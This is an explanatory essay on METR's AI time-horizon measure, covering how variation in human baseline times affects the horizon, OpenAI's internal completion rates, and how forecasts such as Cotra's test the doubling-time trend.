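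The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own programming tasks, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours.

Errors of this kind matter more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If all the testers had worked twice as fast, every task length and every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual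 difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easy ones. Testing this would require data that METR hasn't released.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents complete ordinary research tasks. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of at most about three hours, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in real research,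 and that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap may arise because the estimates count different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced staff, dividing 12 contractor hours by METR's ratio of 5 to 18 gives between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of staff time. This reconciliation is only rough, because the ratio comes from a small set of tasks, and it can't explain a difference in growth rates. Success at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

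### Predictions about later models

Forecasters can make testable predictions from a trend without settling whether progress is linear or exponential. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons and the matching exponential through the horizons themselves give the same date for when a model will complete half of all week-long tasks. METR fits an exponential because, up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line through the raw horizons or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Results from later models can test that choice.

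Cotra (2026) describes a test of this kind in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.5 was then the leading model, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

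The result was weaker evidence about the trend than it looked. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, the horizon would have risen from 5 hours to 6.5 at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or to 9 at the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024. Both values are inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement is consistent with either rate. But starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one.

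*Measuring is not enough anymore*, by a contributor to METR's task set, argues that work like the time horizon both predicts and causes steady progress, as Moore's law did for chips, because companies invest to keep up with the trend. If so, the trend could continue for years even if the horizon is not a good measure of intelligence, and it could break for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a shortage of money. Forecasters also need tests that can measure the outcome. Most of Cotra's range for the end of 2026 was above 16 hours, where METR already considered its January tasks unreliable, so scoring her forecast depends on the longer tasks METR has added since.
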